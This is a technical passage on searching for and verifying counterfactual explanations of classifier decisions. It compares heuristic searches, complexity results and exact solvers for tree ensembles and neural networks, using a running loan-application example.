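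Hase and colleagues compared it with other methods on six text datasets. They trained ten language models per dataset, explained 500 test cases from each, and gave every method the same limit on passes. One of their two scores, comprehensiveness, is the fall in the predicted probability, in percentage points, after removing between 5% and 50% of the words. It is therefore close to an average over part of the minimum output curve. Five of the datasets gave these results:

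| Dataset | LIME | Random search | Parallel Local Search | Parallel Local Search, retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 | 87.4 | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 55.8 | 72.8 | 47.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 42.8 | 56.3 | 38.7 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 32.5 | 37.7 | 24.1 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 35.3 | 40.0 | 27.0 |

Random search draws sets of the right size and keeps the best one. Only Parallel Local Search consistently beat it, though the two were almost equal on SNLI, which has short texts. Taylor Search, a beam search of width 3 that uses gradients to predict which swap will help, did worse than random search in 19 of the 20 comparisons on these five datasets. Any new search should therefore have to beat random sampling with the same number of queries. The comparison did not include plain greedy search, which adds one feature at a time, so it does not show how much Parallel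 Local Search improves on that method.

### Unnatural inputs

The last column of the table comes from a second experiment. A text with half its words missing is unlike anything in the model's training data. Hase and colleagues argue that the model's output on such a text therefore depends partly on chance factors, such as its random initial weights.

To make texts with missing words less unnatural to the models, Hase and colleagues retrained them with a second copy of every training text, with at least half the words removed at random. Accuracy on ordinary test texts fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average, but the searches achieved much less. On BoolQ, comprehensiveness fell from 55.8 to 31.6 for random search and from 72.8 to 47.8 for Parallel Local Search. The researchers conclude that unnatural inputs make it easier to find sets of words that push the model's confidence to an extreme.

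The more combinations an analyst tries in a joint search, the more likely she is to find one that changes the output because the resulting input is strange. An analyst with black-box access can't retrain the classifier, but she can choose how to remove a feature. Hase and colleagues tested different ways of deleting the same random words from the inputs of ordinary models. Accuracy was up to 10 points higher when they replaced the words with a special mask symbol than when they replaced the words' internal representations with zeros.

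### Recombining candidates

Genetic search keeps a population of candidates, alters them at random, and merges pairs of them. Schleich, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *GeCo*, adapted it to look for counterfactuals with few changes:

1. Change one feature of the instance at a time, trying up to 20 values for each feature. Draw the values from a dataset, common ones more often, and keep the 100 best versions.
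2. Change one further feature in each of these versions, trying up to five values.
3. Take the best version for each set of changed features, and merge these versions two at a time.
4. Keep the 100 best of the old and new versions. Repeat from step 2 until the top five all reverse the decision and no new version enters the top five.

A version that reverses the decision scores its distance d from the instance, a number between 0 and 1. Any other version scores

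d + 1 + (1 − output).

Lower scores are better, so every counterfactual ranks above every failed attempt.

In the loan example, the population has room for all five single changes, and step 3 merges A with B. With thirty yes/no features, step 3 would merge all 435 pairs, so GeCo's second generation would include every pair that the pair look-ahead tests. But when features have many candidate values, the first generation can exceed 100 versions, and the search may discard A or B before it can merge them.

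GeCo also lets the analyst group features and set constraints. In one example, a 49-year-old woman needed more education to get the desired result, and the search raised her age to 53 to account for the extra years of study. Such dependent changes can stall a greedy search, but GeCo makes them automatically.

GeCo's search takes many queries. Across four datasets, it examined an average of 15,300 to 62,800 versions of the input per explanation, although it needed only three to five generations. With a decision tree as the classifier, it still took less than 0.3 seconds on average on the two smaller datasets. The same search could be far too expensive on a remote service that charges for each query.

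Schleich and colleagues tested whether GeCo could find large joint changes by building classifiers with known answers. Each classifier gave a positive decision only if every condition on a list held, such as one feature exceeding a certain value. They built twelve classifiers, requiring from 1 to 12 changes, and ran GeCo on 100 credit applicants who failed every condition. GeCo always found a counterfactual whose distance from the applicant was close to the smallest possible. Its running time rose in proportion to the number of conditions.

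This result is weak evidence that genetic search can handle AND rules with twelve features, because the planted classifiers were probably easier than a true plateau. On a plateau, the output stays flat until the last condition holds, so each earlier change increases d without changing the output. Partial combinations then rank below versions with fewer changes and tend to drop out. GeCo's running time rose steadily, which suggests that it could detect progress as it met each condition.

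The tests on real data were also fairly easy. For 5,000 applicants refused by a decision tree trained on the same credit data, GeCo changed an average of 1.27 features, so most applicants needed only one change. A simpler greedy search changed an average of 2.98 and failed for 2.4% of applicants. But that search picked each feature at random and optimised only its value, so one that compared all the features would probably have come closer to GeCo's results.

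MOC, one of the methods in the software package by Dandl and colleagues, uses genetic search to minimise four quantities: the gap between the output and the desired range, the distance from the instance, the number of changed features, and the distance from real data. It does not combine these into one score. A candidate is kept in the final list if no other candidate is at least as good on all four and better on at least one.

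If only the output gap and the number of changes were considered, this list for the loan example would contain the original application, C alone, and A with B. These are the points of the maximum output curve up to the threshold. MOC therefore comes closer than the other searches to returning the curve, but it does not guarantee that its points are the true maxima.

One of MOC's methods for creating its first population uses the ICE curves and is more likely to change features whose curves vary a lot. This works well when the features act separately but badly under an AND rule. In the loan example, A and B have flat curves, so they are among the features it is least likely to change. A random first population is safer when the analyst suspects an interaction.

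Dandl and colleagues demonstrate MOC on a bank customer whose predicted probability of being a good credit risk was 38.2%. The target was at least 60%, and 22 of the 53 candidates MOC returned reached it. All 22 reduced the size of the loan, and several changed nothing else, so a smaller loan alone would be enough for some customers' purposes.

### Starting with many changes

Greedy search starts from the unchanged instance, where no single change reveals an AND rule. An analyst can instead start with many changes. If she changes each yes/no feature with probability ½, a quarter of the random versions will contain both A and B, however many features there are, so she needs four queries on average to find one. A rule that requires ten changes would take 1,024 queries on average, whereas thirty features have about 30 million sets of ten to test. Once she finds a version that alters the output,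 she can undo the unnecessary changes one by one. LIME-C and SHAP-C benefit in the same way because their samples also change many features at once.

However, a random version also changes about half of the other features. Some of these changes may lower the output and hide the effect, and the version as a whole may describe an applicant who could not exist.

NICE avoids implausible starting points by using a real case. Among the instances in a dataset that have the other decision and that the classifier labelled correctly, it finds the one most similar to the applicant. It then copies values from this neighbour into the application one at a time. At each step it chooses the value that moves the output furthest towards the desired range relative to the changes, distance or implausibility it adds. If the applicant and the neighbour differ in d features, this takes at most d(d + 1)/2 queries,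 as many as a complete greedy run over those features. Because the neighbour has the other decision, the search always ends with a counterfactual.

Suppose the nearest successful applicant supplied A, B and E. NICE first tests each change alone, and each leaves the output at 0.30. If it picks A or B, it adds the other in the next round and stops at two changes, but if it picks E, it ends with three. Using this neighbour excludes C, which misled greedy search. If the neighbour also had longer employment, NICE would start with C and return three changes, or four if it picked E next. The neighbour therefore limits the search to a few features, but NICE is still greedy among them and can never return a change that the neighbour doesn't have.

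Dandl and colleagues compared MOC and NICE on six datasets, using five types of model and ten instances from each dataset. They extended NICE to return several counterfactuals and ran it once with each of three scoring measures. On average, MOC changed fewer features and stayed closer to the instance, while NICE's counterfactuals were closer to real data. A third method, which returned the nearest real cases with the desired result, was the fastest but changed the most features. With 100 features, NICE took about twice as long as MOC because each of its three runs could need 5,050 queries. The datasets were ordinary ones without planted interactions, so the comparison does not show which method is better at finding AND rules.

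DFEST, a method for numerical features, needs only the classifier's decision, not its predicted probability. Kelly and Jiang (2023) describe its two stages in *Feature Instability Search for Multi-Way Explainability*. In the first, the program picks random directions that change all the features together and moves outward from the instance along each until the decision changes. In the second, it starts from the nearest point where the decision changed and moves back towards the instance to find how close it can get while keeping the new decision. It records the features that moved at least half as far as the one that moved most, then tests similar combinations.

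For an AND rule with two conditions, both features must move the right way. A quarter of random directions do this, but with ten conditions only 1 in 1,024 does. In a space with n dimensions, each feature also changes by only about 1/√n of the length of a typical step, so the search has to move further before any one feature changes enough, and by then the others have also changed a great deal.

Kelly and Jiang tested DFEST on an artificial model for which they had fixed the correct ranking of feature combinations. They measured how far each method's ranking was from the correct one, in both order and content. With up to 64 features, DFEST did clearly better than LIME and a random ranking, but with 128 it did about the same as LIME. In one series of runs, they gave the second stage 10,000 points from the first, which implies more than 10,000 queries.

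LIME was at a disadvantage in this test because it ranks only single features and the correct answers were combinations. The artificial model also suited DFEST's second stage. Combinations similar to the best one were nearly as good, so testing similar combinations led towards it, which would not happen with a true AND rule.

### Methods and benchmarks in 2026

*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compares counterfactual methods under identical conditions. Earlier studies had used different data splits, models and definitions of success, which made their results hard to combine. The benchmark has 14 methods and 18 datasets, 13 for classification and 5 for predicting a number. For each classification dataset, the methods explained a logistic regression and a small neural network.

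Most methods that explain single instances reversed the decision every time. DiCE, which generates several different counterfactuals at once, changed the smallest share of features. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which use a learned model of the data to keep counterfactuals plausible, produced the most realistic ones. Among the seven methods compared on classification, average running times ranged from 11.7 seconds for CCHVAE to 474 seconds for CEGP, which steers the search towards typical members of the other class. Methods that look for one rule for everybody succeeded less often. For example, the changes AReS proposed for a census dataset worked for only 17% of people.

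The benchmark does not test the hardest part of the search problem, so a success rate near 100% does not show that the problem is solved. A method can reverse every decision and still change more features than necessary. Furman and colleagues report the share of features changed but not how far this is from the minimum. They also tested no tree ensembles, where ties are common, and their 14 methods do not include GeCo, MOC or NICE. A benchmark with planted AND rules of different lengths, no partial credit and a fixed number of queries would test more directly whether the search problem is solved.

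Another approach starts with a counterfactual from any method and tries to achieve the same result with fewer changes. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, Bian and Cao, 2024, a paper for ICLR 2026) does this for groups of instances. In its example, an online shop wants more of its four visitors to register. One plan gets two of them to register by changing four values in the data, and another does so by changing two.

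The COLA method first pairs the original instances with the counterfactuals to minimize the total squared distance between partners. The "joint distribution" in the paper's title refers to this pairing, not to the joint distribution of the features. COLA then calculates Shapley values for each instance, using the partner's values for the features left out. It randomly draws a limited number of feature changes, favoring those with larger Shapley values, and copies the new feature values from the partner.

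Suppose another method recommends all five changes to the loan applicant, giving an output of 0.80. The Shapley values for these changes are 0.25 each for A and B, 0.10 for C, −0.10 for the larger loan (D) and 0 for E. Because the starting counterfactual already contains both A and B, these values show that the two matter, which single-feature analysis does not. But COLA ignores the sign of the values when it randomly draws changes, so it is as likely to draw D as C, even though D lowers the output. With a limit of two changes and no repeats, COLA picks both A and B 40% of the time, whereas choosing the two changes with the largest values would always pick them.

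Across four datasets, twelve models and five counterfactual methods, You and colleagues achieved the same effects with 26% to 45% of the original changes. The existing methods thus made many more changes than necessary, so the size of their explanations is not evidence of how many changes are needed. The theoretical guarantee for the pairing assumes that a small change in the input cannot make the output jump. This means the guarantee does not cover tree ensembles, though the procedure still runs on them.

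*DISCOVER* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends the search for group counterfactuals to models without gradients. In each round, the program selects the instances that contribute most to the remaining mismatch, proposes several sets of edits to them by random or genetic search, and keeps the best. The current version of the data, which in the first round is the original, is always among the options, so a round cannot make the result worse by the measure the program uses.

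### Choosing a search

The length of the suspected rule matters more than the number of features, because it determines whether partial solutions give any sign of progress. An analyst who doesn't know the length can start with a few dozen random versions, each with half the features changed, then test all pairs if the number of queries is manageable. The table gives rough query counts for one explanation.

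| Number of features | Query budget | Type of model | Expected interaction | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15, yes/no | Up to 32,768 | Any | Any size | Every combination |
| Up to 100, yes/no | About 5,000 | Any that returns probabilities | Two features | Pair look-ahead |
| Up to 100, yes/no | About 4,000 for width 10 and five changes | Any that returns probabilities | Three or more, with some gain along the way | Beam search |
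| Dozens or more, yes/no | About 1,000 for a rule of ten | Any | Up to ten, no gain along the way, few harmful changes | Random versions with half the features changed, then pruning |
| Hundreds of words or similar features | About 1,000 for each set size | Any that returns probabilities | Many features with small effects | Parallel Local Search |
| Dozens, mixed types, with constraints | 15,000 to 60,000 | Fast to query | Several, with some gain along the way | GeCo, or MOC for a list of trade-offs |
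| Any number, with d differences from a similar real case | At most d(d + 1)/2 | Any that returns probabilities, plus labelled data | Any size that the real case contains | NICE |
| Up to about 64, numerical | More than 10,000 | Returns only decisions | A few features | DFEST |
| Dozens or more | No queries needed | Tree ensemble open to inspection | Any size | Exact solver |

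## Proving that no smaller change exists

In the loan example, all five single changes end in a refusal. These five queries cover every version of the application with exactly one change, so they already prove that proof of income (A) with a guarantor (B) is a smallest counterfactual.

A heuristic search checks only some of the possible changes to an input, so it can miss a counterfactual that exists. *Counterfactual Maps* compares several methods on random forests of 100 trees, using 1,000 inputs for each of five datasets. Exact methods found a counterfactual for every input. Feature Tweaking, which works on one tree at a time, found none for 41% to 93% of the inputs, depending on the dataset. DiCE failed for 1% to 17%, and the counterfactuals it did find were on average up to 4.8 times as far from the input as necessary.

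*Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about adversarial attacks, which search for small changes to an image that alter a neural network's answer. To rule out a smaller counterfactual, the analyst has to try every smaller set of changes or reason about the classifier's structure.

### The cost of trying every set

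If n features may change and each has v candidate values, the number of versions with exactly k changes is

C(n, k) · vᵏ,

where C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) is the number of sets of k features and vᵏ is the number of ways to fill each set. To prove that a counterfactual with k changes is a smallest one, the analyst queries every version with fewer than k. For thirty features, this takes:

| Changes to rule out | Queries, 1 candidate value | Queries, 5 candidate values |
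|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 150 |
| Up to 2 | 465 | 11,025 |
| Up to 3 | 4,525 | 518,525 |
| Up to 5 | 174,436 | 462,977,900 |

At 1,000 queries per second, ruling out every set of up to five changes takes about three minutes if each feature has one candidate value, and more than five days if each has five. With one candidate value per feature, greedy search needs only 165 queries to make six changes, but it doesn't prove that no smaller set would change the classifier's output.

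A complete search needs only the classifier's decisions, so it also works on a system that returns no probabilities. But the proof covers only the candidate values, so a smaller counterfactual can still lie between the values of a coarse grid.

### How the difficulty depends on the classifier

An analyst who can inspect the classifier may not need to try every set of features. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied how much inspection helps in determining whether changing at most k features can reverse the decision. They considered different classifiers with yes/no features.

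For a linear classifier, the analyst can sort the features by how much each contributes, as Martens and Provost did with words. For a decision tree, she checks every leaf that gives the other decision and counts the tests on the path to it that the instance fails. The lowest count is the size of the smallest counterfactual. If a tree's only approving leaf requires a guarantor and proof of income, an applicant with neither needs two changes. Both methods run in polynomial time, so their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

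Barceló and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for neural networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. A proposed set of changes is quick to check, but an algorithm that always finds one in polynomial time exists only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

A single tree is easy, but tree ensembles are also hard because one input has to reach suitable leaves in many trees at once. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, show that the problem stays hard even if every tree is tiny. It can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of trees, so the difficulty comes from having many of them. Trying every set of k features takes time that grows roughly as nᵏ. The paper also gives evidence that a much faster algorithm, in which k affects only a constant factor, is unlikely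 to exist for forests.

Finding the smallest set of features that guarantees the current decision can be harder than finding the smallest change that alters it. Bassan and colleagues note that the former is NP-hard even for a single decision tree.

Even an approximate answer can be hard to compute, according to Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. They consider the objective of Wachter and colleagues, which adds the error in the output to the distance from the instance. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best one. The theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, forests that average their trees, and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

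This result is less discouraging than it sounds, because the hard part must be finding any input with the requested output, and an analyst with a successful applicant on file may already have one. To see why, suppose that distance is the number of changed features, with so little weight that the best solution reaches the requested output exactly. Any other input with that output changes at most n features, and the best one changes at least one, so the other is at most n times worse. An older theorem that Artelt and colleagues quote bears more directly on the size of the change. For a ReLU network, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a total change within a factor of about the natural logarithm of the number of neurons of the smallest, again unless P = NP. For 1,000 neurons, that factor is about 7.

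Requiring the changed input to be plausible can make the problem hard even for a linear classifier, and NP-complete if a neural network judges plausibility. But these theorems all concern the worst case, and Artelt and colleagues call for more work on the average case. Exact solvers finish within seconds on many real classifiers.

### Contrastive explanations

Logic-based methods often look for a subset-minimal set instead of a smallest one. For a set S of features, they ask whether the decision can change when the features in S are free to take any values and all others stay fixed. Formally, S allows the decision to change if

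there is an x′ with x′ⱼ = xⱼ for every j outside S, and f(x′) and f(x) lie on opposite sides of t.

A contrastive explanation is a set S that allows the change, while no proper subset of S does. *No silver bullet* and *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) both use this definition.

Since freeing more features never makes the change impossible, the analyst can find a contrastive explanation by deleting features one at a time:

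1. Let S contain every feature.
2. Pick a feature in S that she has not tested yet, and check whether the rest of S still allows the decision to change. If so, delete the feature. Otherwise keep it for good.
3. Repeat step 2 until she has tested every feature.

In the loan example, she first fixes A at 0. The other four features can then raise the output to at most 0.40, so A stays in S. B stays for the same reason. When she fixes C (longer employment) at 0, the output can still reach 0.80, so she deletes C. She also deletes D (the larger loan) and E (the new phone number), which leaves A and B in S.

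The result is always subset-minimal. If a feature j stayed in S, then S without j did not allow the change when j was tested. The final set without j is a subset of that earlier set, so it does not allow the change either. Every proper subset of the final set lacks at least one of its features, so none allows the change.

The procedure takes only n tests, but each test requires its own search. When the analyst fixes feature A, for example, she has to rule out all 16 combinations of the other four features. With black-box access, this may be no faster than trying every set, so the method is mainly useful with a solver that can use the classifier's structure to carry out each test.

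The result also depends on the order of deletion. In the earlier example, three independent changes, each adding 0.08, replace C. If the analyst tests A and B first, she can delete both because the three small changes together reach 0.54, leaving three features. If she tests the small changes first, she ends up with A and B.

### Why pruning with fixed values can fail

Heuristic searches instead give each changed feature one fixed replacement value, then prune by undoing changes one at a time while keeping the others. With fixed values, adding a change to a counterfactual can make it stop being one, so failing to undo any single change doesn't prove that the result is subset-minimal.

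A small counterexample is a classifier that applies an XOR rule to three boxes on a form. It outputs 0.80 if the applicant ticks an odd number of boxes and 0.30 otherwise. The original form is empty, and a search has found that ticking all three boxes brings approval.

| Boxes ticked | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | Refuse |
| Any one | 0.80 | Approve |
| Any two | 0.30 | Refuse |
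| All three | 0.80 | Approve |

Undoing any one of the three changes leads to a refusal, so pruning stops and the analyst tells the applicant that she must tick all three boxes, even though ticking any one alone would be enough. Deletion with free values avoids this mistake. The analyst fixes box 1 as empty and leaves the other two free. Ticking box 2 alone then leads to approval, so she deletes box 1. She then deletes box 2 because ticking box 3 alone is also enough, and stops with box 3 as the only feature left.

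To prove that k fixed changes are subset-minimal, the analyst can query every proper subset except the empty one, which takes 2ᵏ − 2 queries (6 for three changes and 1,022 for ten). Undoing each change separately is enough if no change can turn an approval back into a refusal. This holds in the loan example, where D lowers the output but never takes an approved application below 0.50.

### Exact search in tree ensembles

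The output of a tree ensemble is constant within each region between the trees' thresholds, so an exact search has only finitely many regions to consider. Each region corresponds to a combination of one leaf from every tree, so T trees with L leaves each allow up to Lᵀ regions. Many of these combinations are impossible because their leaves require contradictory feature values. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very Fast, Approximate Counterfactual Explanations for Decision Forests*, counted the regions that remain and found more than a million with only a few trees.

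Integer programming avoids listing the regions. OCEAN, the method of Parmentier and Vidal, describes the forest with linear constraints. The changed input must reach exactly one leaf in each tree, those leaves must agree with its feature values, and their combined vote must favour the other decision. A solver then minimises the distance between this input and the original instance. It splits the problem into cases, calculates the smallest distance each case could allow, and discards any case that cannot beat the best solution so far. When no cases remain, the best solution found is provably the closest.

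With 100 trees of depth 5, OCEAN took between 0.6 and 43 seconds per explanation in the *Counterfactual Maps* tests. It soon becomes impractical with larger trees. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada tested forests of 100 fully grown trees. With about 50 leaves per tree, OCEAN took 2 to 5 seconds. With about 600 leaves per tree, on a spam-detection dataset with 57 features, it averaged 76 seconds with one distance measure and exceeded the 500-second limit with another. It exceeded the limit on all the larger problems.

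A MaxSAT solver satisfies every hard condition while maximising the total weight of the soft conditions it satisfies. Ignatiev and colleagues encode the structure of boosted trees as hard conditions and the scores in their leaves as weights. The solver can then test whether the decision could change while certain features stay fixed, which is the test that deletion requires. Their classifiers had 7 to 60 features and 50 trees per class, each with a depth of 3 or 4. Finding one contrastive explanation took 0.8 seconds on average, and the solver finished for all 3,755 predictions.

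The same solver took much longer to find all the smallest counterfactuals. For 428 of the predictions, it did not finish within five minutes. For the others, the median number of closest regions with a different decision was 19, but one prediction had 17,697.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada simplify the problem by searching only "live" regions, those that contain at least one case from the dataset. There are at most as many live regions as cases, and the distance from the instance to each region is quick to calculate. Their method, LIRE, took 1.3 seconds on a forest with 1,000 trees and 2,400 features. LIRE finds the exact closest counterfactual within the live regions, but a closer one may exist outside them. For example, if no past applicant had supplied both A and B, LIRE might never consider that pair. Its counterfactuals were about twice as far away as the true closest ones on a breast-cancer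 dataset, and about eleven times as far on the spam dataset. However, a region that contains real cases is more likely to be plausible.

*Counterfactual Maps* does most of the computation before any decision is explained. A program first converts the forest into a list of non-overlapping boxes that gives the same decision for every input. It then groups the boxes by decision and arranges each group in a search tree, where every node stores the limits of a larger box that encloses all the boxes beneath it. To explain a decision, the program searches for the closest counterfactual and skips any node whose outer box is farther from the input than the best one found so far. This search provably finds the closest counterfactual and takes between 1 and 45 milliseconds.

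Preparation took less than a second for two of the five datasets, but 557 seconds for the breast-cancer dataset, where the method saves time over OCEAN only after about 500 explanations. On a diabetes dataset, where OCEAN is slower, 11 explanations are enough. Integer programming is therefore the better choice for an analyst explaining a single refusal, while a lender that has to explain every refusal would benefit from the map. Converting the forest is still the bottleneck for larger ensembles, since the number of boxes can grow exponentially.

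| Method | Largest or typical problem | Time per explanation | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer programming (OCEAN) | 100 trees of depth 5, 7 to 23 features | 0.6 to 43 seconds | Closest |
| MaxSAT with deletion | 50 trees per class, 7 to 60 features | 0.8 seconds on average | Subset-minimal |
| Live regions (LIRE) | 1,000 trees, 2,400 features | 1.3 seconds | Closest among regions with data |
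| Counterfactual maps | 100 trees of depth 5, 7 to 23 features | 1 to 45 milliseconds after preparation | Closest |

"Closest" in the table refers to the size of the changes, not their number. With yes/no features, size and number are the same, so a proof that a counterfactual is the closest also proves that none changes fewer features. With numerical features, the closest counterfactual may change many features slightly while another changes only one.

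### Guaranteed output bounds for neural networks

Integer programming can also handle ReLU networks, because a yes/no variable can record whether each unit is on or off. Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units and at most 1,121 parameters. The solver took 0.3 seconds on average, and at most 28 seconds, to find a contrastive explanation and a further guarantee about other inputs. Image classifiers often have millions of parameters, and Fel and colleagues note that early exact methods struggled even with small networks.

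Verified perturbation analysis gives up exactness to handle larger networks. It calculates upper and lower bounds on the output for all inputs in a given set. In the simplest version, a program passes a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. In the loan formula, if A stays at 0 while every other feature may take any value from 0 to 1, then 0.10C lies between 0 and 0.10, −0.10D lies between −0.10 and 0, and 0.50AB is 0. The output must therefore lie between 0.20 and 0.40, which proves, without querying the model, that every counterfactual changes A.

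These bounds can be too wide because the program treats each part of the calculation separately. Suppose one unit of a network adds 0.30E to the output and another subtracts the same amount. The two always cancel, but the program allows for 0.30 from one and 0 from the other, so the upper bound rises from 0.40 to 0.70. Since this is above the threshold, the analyst can't tell whether a smaller change exists. Methods such as CROWN, which track how the units depend on the inputs, give tighter bounds but require more computation.

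With an upper bound U(k) on all versions with at most k changes, the analyst can enclose the maximum output curve from both sides:

H(k) ≤ M(k) ≤ U(k),

where H(k) is the highest output that greedy search has found. If U(k) is below the threshold, no k changes are enough. If the threshold lies between H(k) and U(k), the question stays open. To obtain U(k), she can calculate one bound for each set of k features and take the highest. That requires C(n, k) calculations instead of C(n, k) · vᵏ queries, and it covers the whole range of each feature instead of a few candidate values. She does need the network's weights.

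Fel and colleagues use such bounds to score the regions of an image. They calculate how far another class could get ahead if every pixel may change, then repeat the calculation with one region fixed. The region's score is the difference between the two results. In the loan example, the highest output is 0.90 when all five features may change and 0.40 when either A or B is fixed. The two parts of the AND rule, A and B, therefore score highest at 0.50 each, while C scores 0.10 and D and E score 0.

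### Monotone classifiers

A few queries can prove a lot about a monotone classifier without access to its structure. A classifier is monotone if every feature has a direction in which changing it never turns an approval into a refusal. The decisions in the loan example are monotone at a threshold of 0.50, because changes A and B only help and the other three never affect the decision.

An analyst who knows this can prove in three queries that A and B form the smallest counterfactual. She makes every change except A, and the lender refuses. No smaller set without A can succeed either, so every counterfactual must include A. The same test shows that every counterfactual must include B. She then changes only A and B, and the lender approves. With thirty features, the proof would still take three queries.

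She can also find A and B quickly. If she makes all the changes one after another, the decision switches only once. She can find the change that switches it by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about log₂ n queries, or five for thirty features.

Blanc and colleagues developed an algorithm that finds every smallest counterfactual for a monotone classifier with yes/no features. It constructs the necessary parts of a decision tree that gives the same decisions as the classifier:

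1. Find a certificate, a small set of feature values that settles the decision whatever the other features are. In the loan example, A = 1 and B = 1 form a certificate for approval.
2. Split the tree on every feature in the certificate. On each branch, query the version with all remaining features at 0 and the version with all of them at 1. If the two decisions agree, the branch ends there, because a monotone decision cannot differ in between. Otherwise, find a certificate for that branch and split again.
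3. Follow the instance's own path through the tree, then the paths that depart from it by one change, by two, and so on, until one ends in the other decision.

If the smallest counterfactual has Δ changes, the algorithm needs at most

S^O(Δ) · log n

queries, where O(Δ) stands for at most a constant multiple of Δ. S is the classifier's sensitivity, the largest number of features that can each reverse the decision alone, counted at whichever input has the most. In the loan example S is 2, because an applicant with both documents fails if she withdraws either one. It would still be 2 with a thousand irrelevant features, whereas trying every set takes n^O(Δ) queries. The bound is theoretical, and the unknown constant in the exponent means that it cannot predict the number of queries for a particular classifier.

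Blanc and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. Suppose a classifier has S relevant features and approves anyone who changes more than Δ of them, as well as anyone who changes one secret set of exactly Δ. The secret set is the only smallest counterfactual, and all other sets of that size are refused. After q queries, an algorithm finds the secret set with probability at most (q + 1) / C(S, Δ). With 30 relevant features and a secret set of five, 1,000 queries give a chance of at most 0.7%. Artelt and colleagues list monotone classifiers among the easy cases, but they presumably mean finding subset-minimal sets, since this classifier is monotone and a polynomial number of queries cannot guarantee finding its smallest set.

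Another of their theorems concerns searches in which each query differs from an earlier one in exactly one feature, as in greedy and beam search. Suppose that only one of n features matters, and that changing it reverses the decision. After q queries, such a search has changed at most q − 1 different features, so its chance of success is at most q/n. With 1,000 features, it succeeds at most 10% of the time after 100 queries, while repeatedly halving the list of features finds the right one in about ten. The difference matters little with thirty features, because a search can try them all.

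Neither the algorithm nor this lower bound covers the XOR rule with two boxes, which is not monotone because ticking the second box takes the approval away. On this rule, the algorithm would query the form with no boxes ticked and with both ticked, receive two refusals, and wrongly report that the decision never changes. The lower bound shows only that some monotone classifiers are hard for searches that change one feature at a time. Under the XOR rule, such a search finds a counterfactual with its first change.

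### Guarantees that cover other inputs

An ordinary counterfactual describes a single input, so the applicant can't tell from it whether A and B would still be enough if she also asked for a larger loan. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore add a second list, the support, of features that must keep their current values. The remaining features can then take any values without affecting the new decision.

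For A and B at a threshold of 0.50, the support is empty, because the output stays between 0.70 and 0.90 whatever else changes. At a threshold of 0.75, the support contains loan size, because a larger loan could lower the output to 0.70. To find the support, a solver starts with all the unchanged features and deletes them one at a time, as long as the new decision remains certain.

For the tree ensembles, the average explanation changed 2.0 features and had 8.2 in its support. For the neural networks, whose datasets averaged 27 features, it changed 2.1 and had 20.6 in its support. A guarantee for a neural network may therefore require most of the applicant's file to stay unchanged.

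Ignatiev and colleagues prove only that their sets are subset-minimal, so a different set may contain fewer features. DiCE, which offers no guarantee, changed fewer features than the formal method for 13% of the predictions by tree ensembles and 20% of those by neural networks.

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) define nine desirable properties of counterfactual methods, derive five types of counterfactual from them, and find that nearly all existing methods produce the same type. They also prove that some of the properties are incompatible. For example, no method can always provide an explanation while also including only new values in it and ensuring that every input with those values receives a different decision.

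For example, under the XOR rule with two boxes, no list of boxes to tick can guarantee approval, because the applicant also needs to know that she should leave the other box empty, as it already is.

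## Checking and reporting a joint change

Most searches of a black box find a set of changes that reverses the decision without proving that the applicant needs every change in it. A few more queries usually settle that. The analyst also has to check whether the changed application could exist, and whether it would still succeed if the applicant followed the advice imperfectly.

### Pruning

In the loan example, a greedy search that accepts ties and tries features in alphabetical order ends with longer employment (C), proof of income (A) and a guarantor (B), at an output of 0.90. To prune this set, the analyst undoes one change at a time while keeping the other two:

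| Change undone | Changes left | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A, B | 0.80 | Approve |
| A | B, C | 0.40 | Refuse |
| B | A, C | 0.40 | Refuse |

The approval stands without C, so she drops it. She then repeats the test with only A and B, because removing C may have made an unnecessary change necessary, or the reverse. Undoing either one now returns the output to 0.30, so she keeps both.

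The result can depend on the order in which she undoes the changes, as it does with deletion, so she should try undoing the most burdensome ones first. With a numerical feature, she can also undo part of a change, for example by lowering a proposed income step by step until the lender refuses.

### Evaluating every subset

Pruning looks at only some of the subsets, and the XOR rule with three boxes showed that it can stop too early. Fernández-Loría and colleagues avoid this in their own search. When their algorithm finds a set that reverses the decision, it tests all the subsets and returns the smallest one that also works. The number of subsets doubles with every change, so it pays to prune first. For A and B there are only four:

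| Changes made | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | Refuse |
| A | 0.30 | Refuse |
| B | 0.30 | Refuse |
| A and B | 0.80 | Approve |

The classifier's outputs belong in the table along with its decisions, because the decisions alone would look the same whether the features interact or two small gains add up to cross the threshold.

*Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens, 2023) presents the same information in a chart. Its "Constellation chart" has a large dot for each single change and a small dot for each combination of changes. The dots are placed along an axis according to the classifier's output, and a line marks the threshold. The paper applies the chart to Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. DiCE's counterfactual included a new occupation, but the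 chart showed that the prediction would switch without it.

### Testing the search

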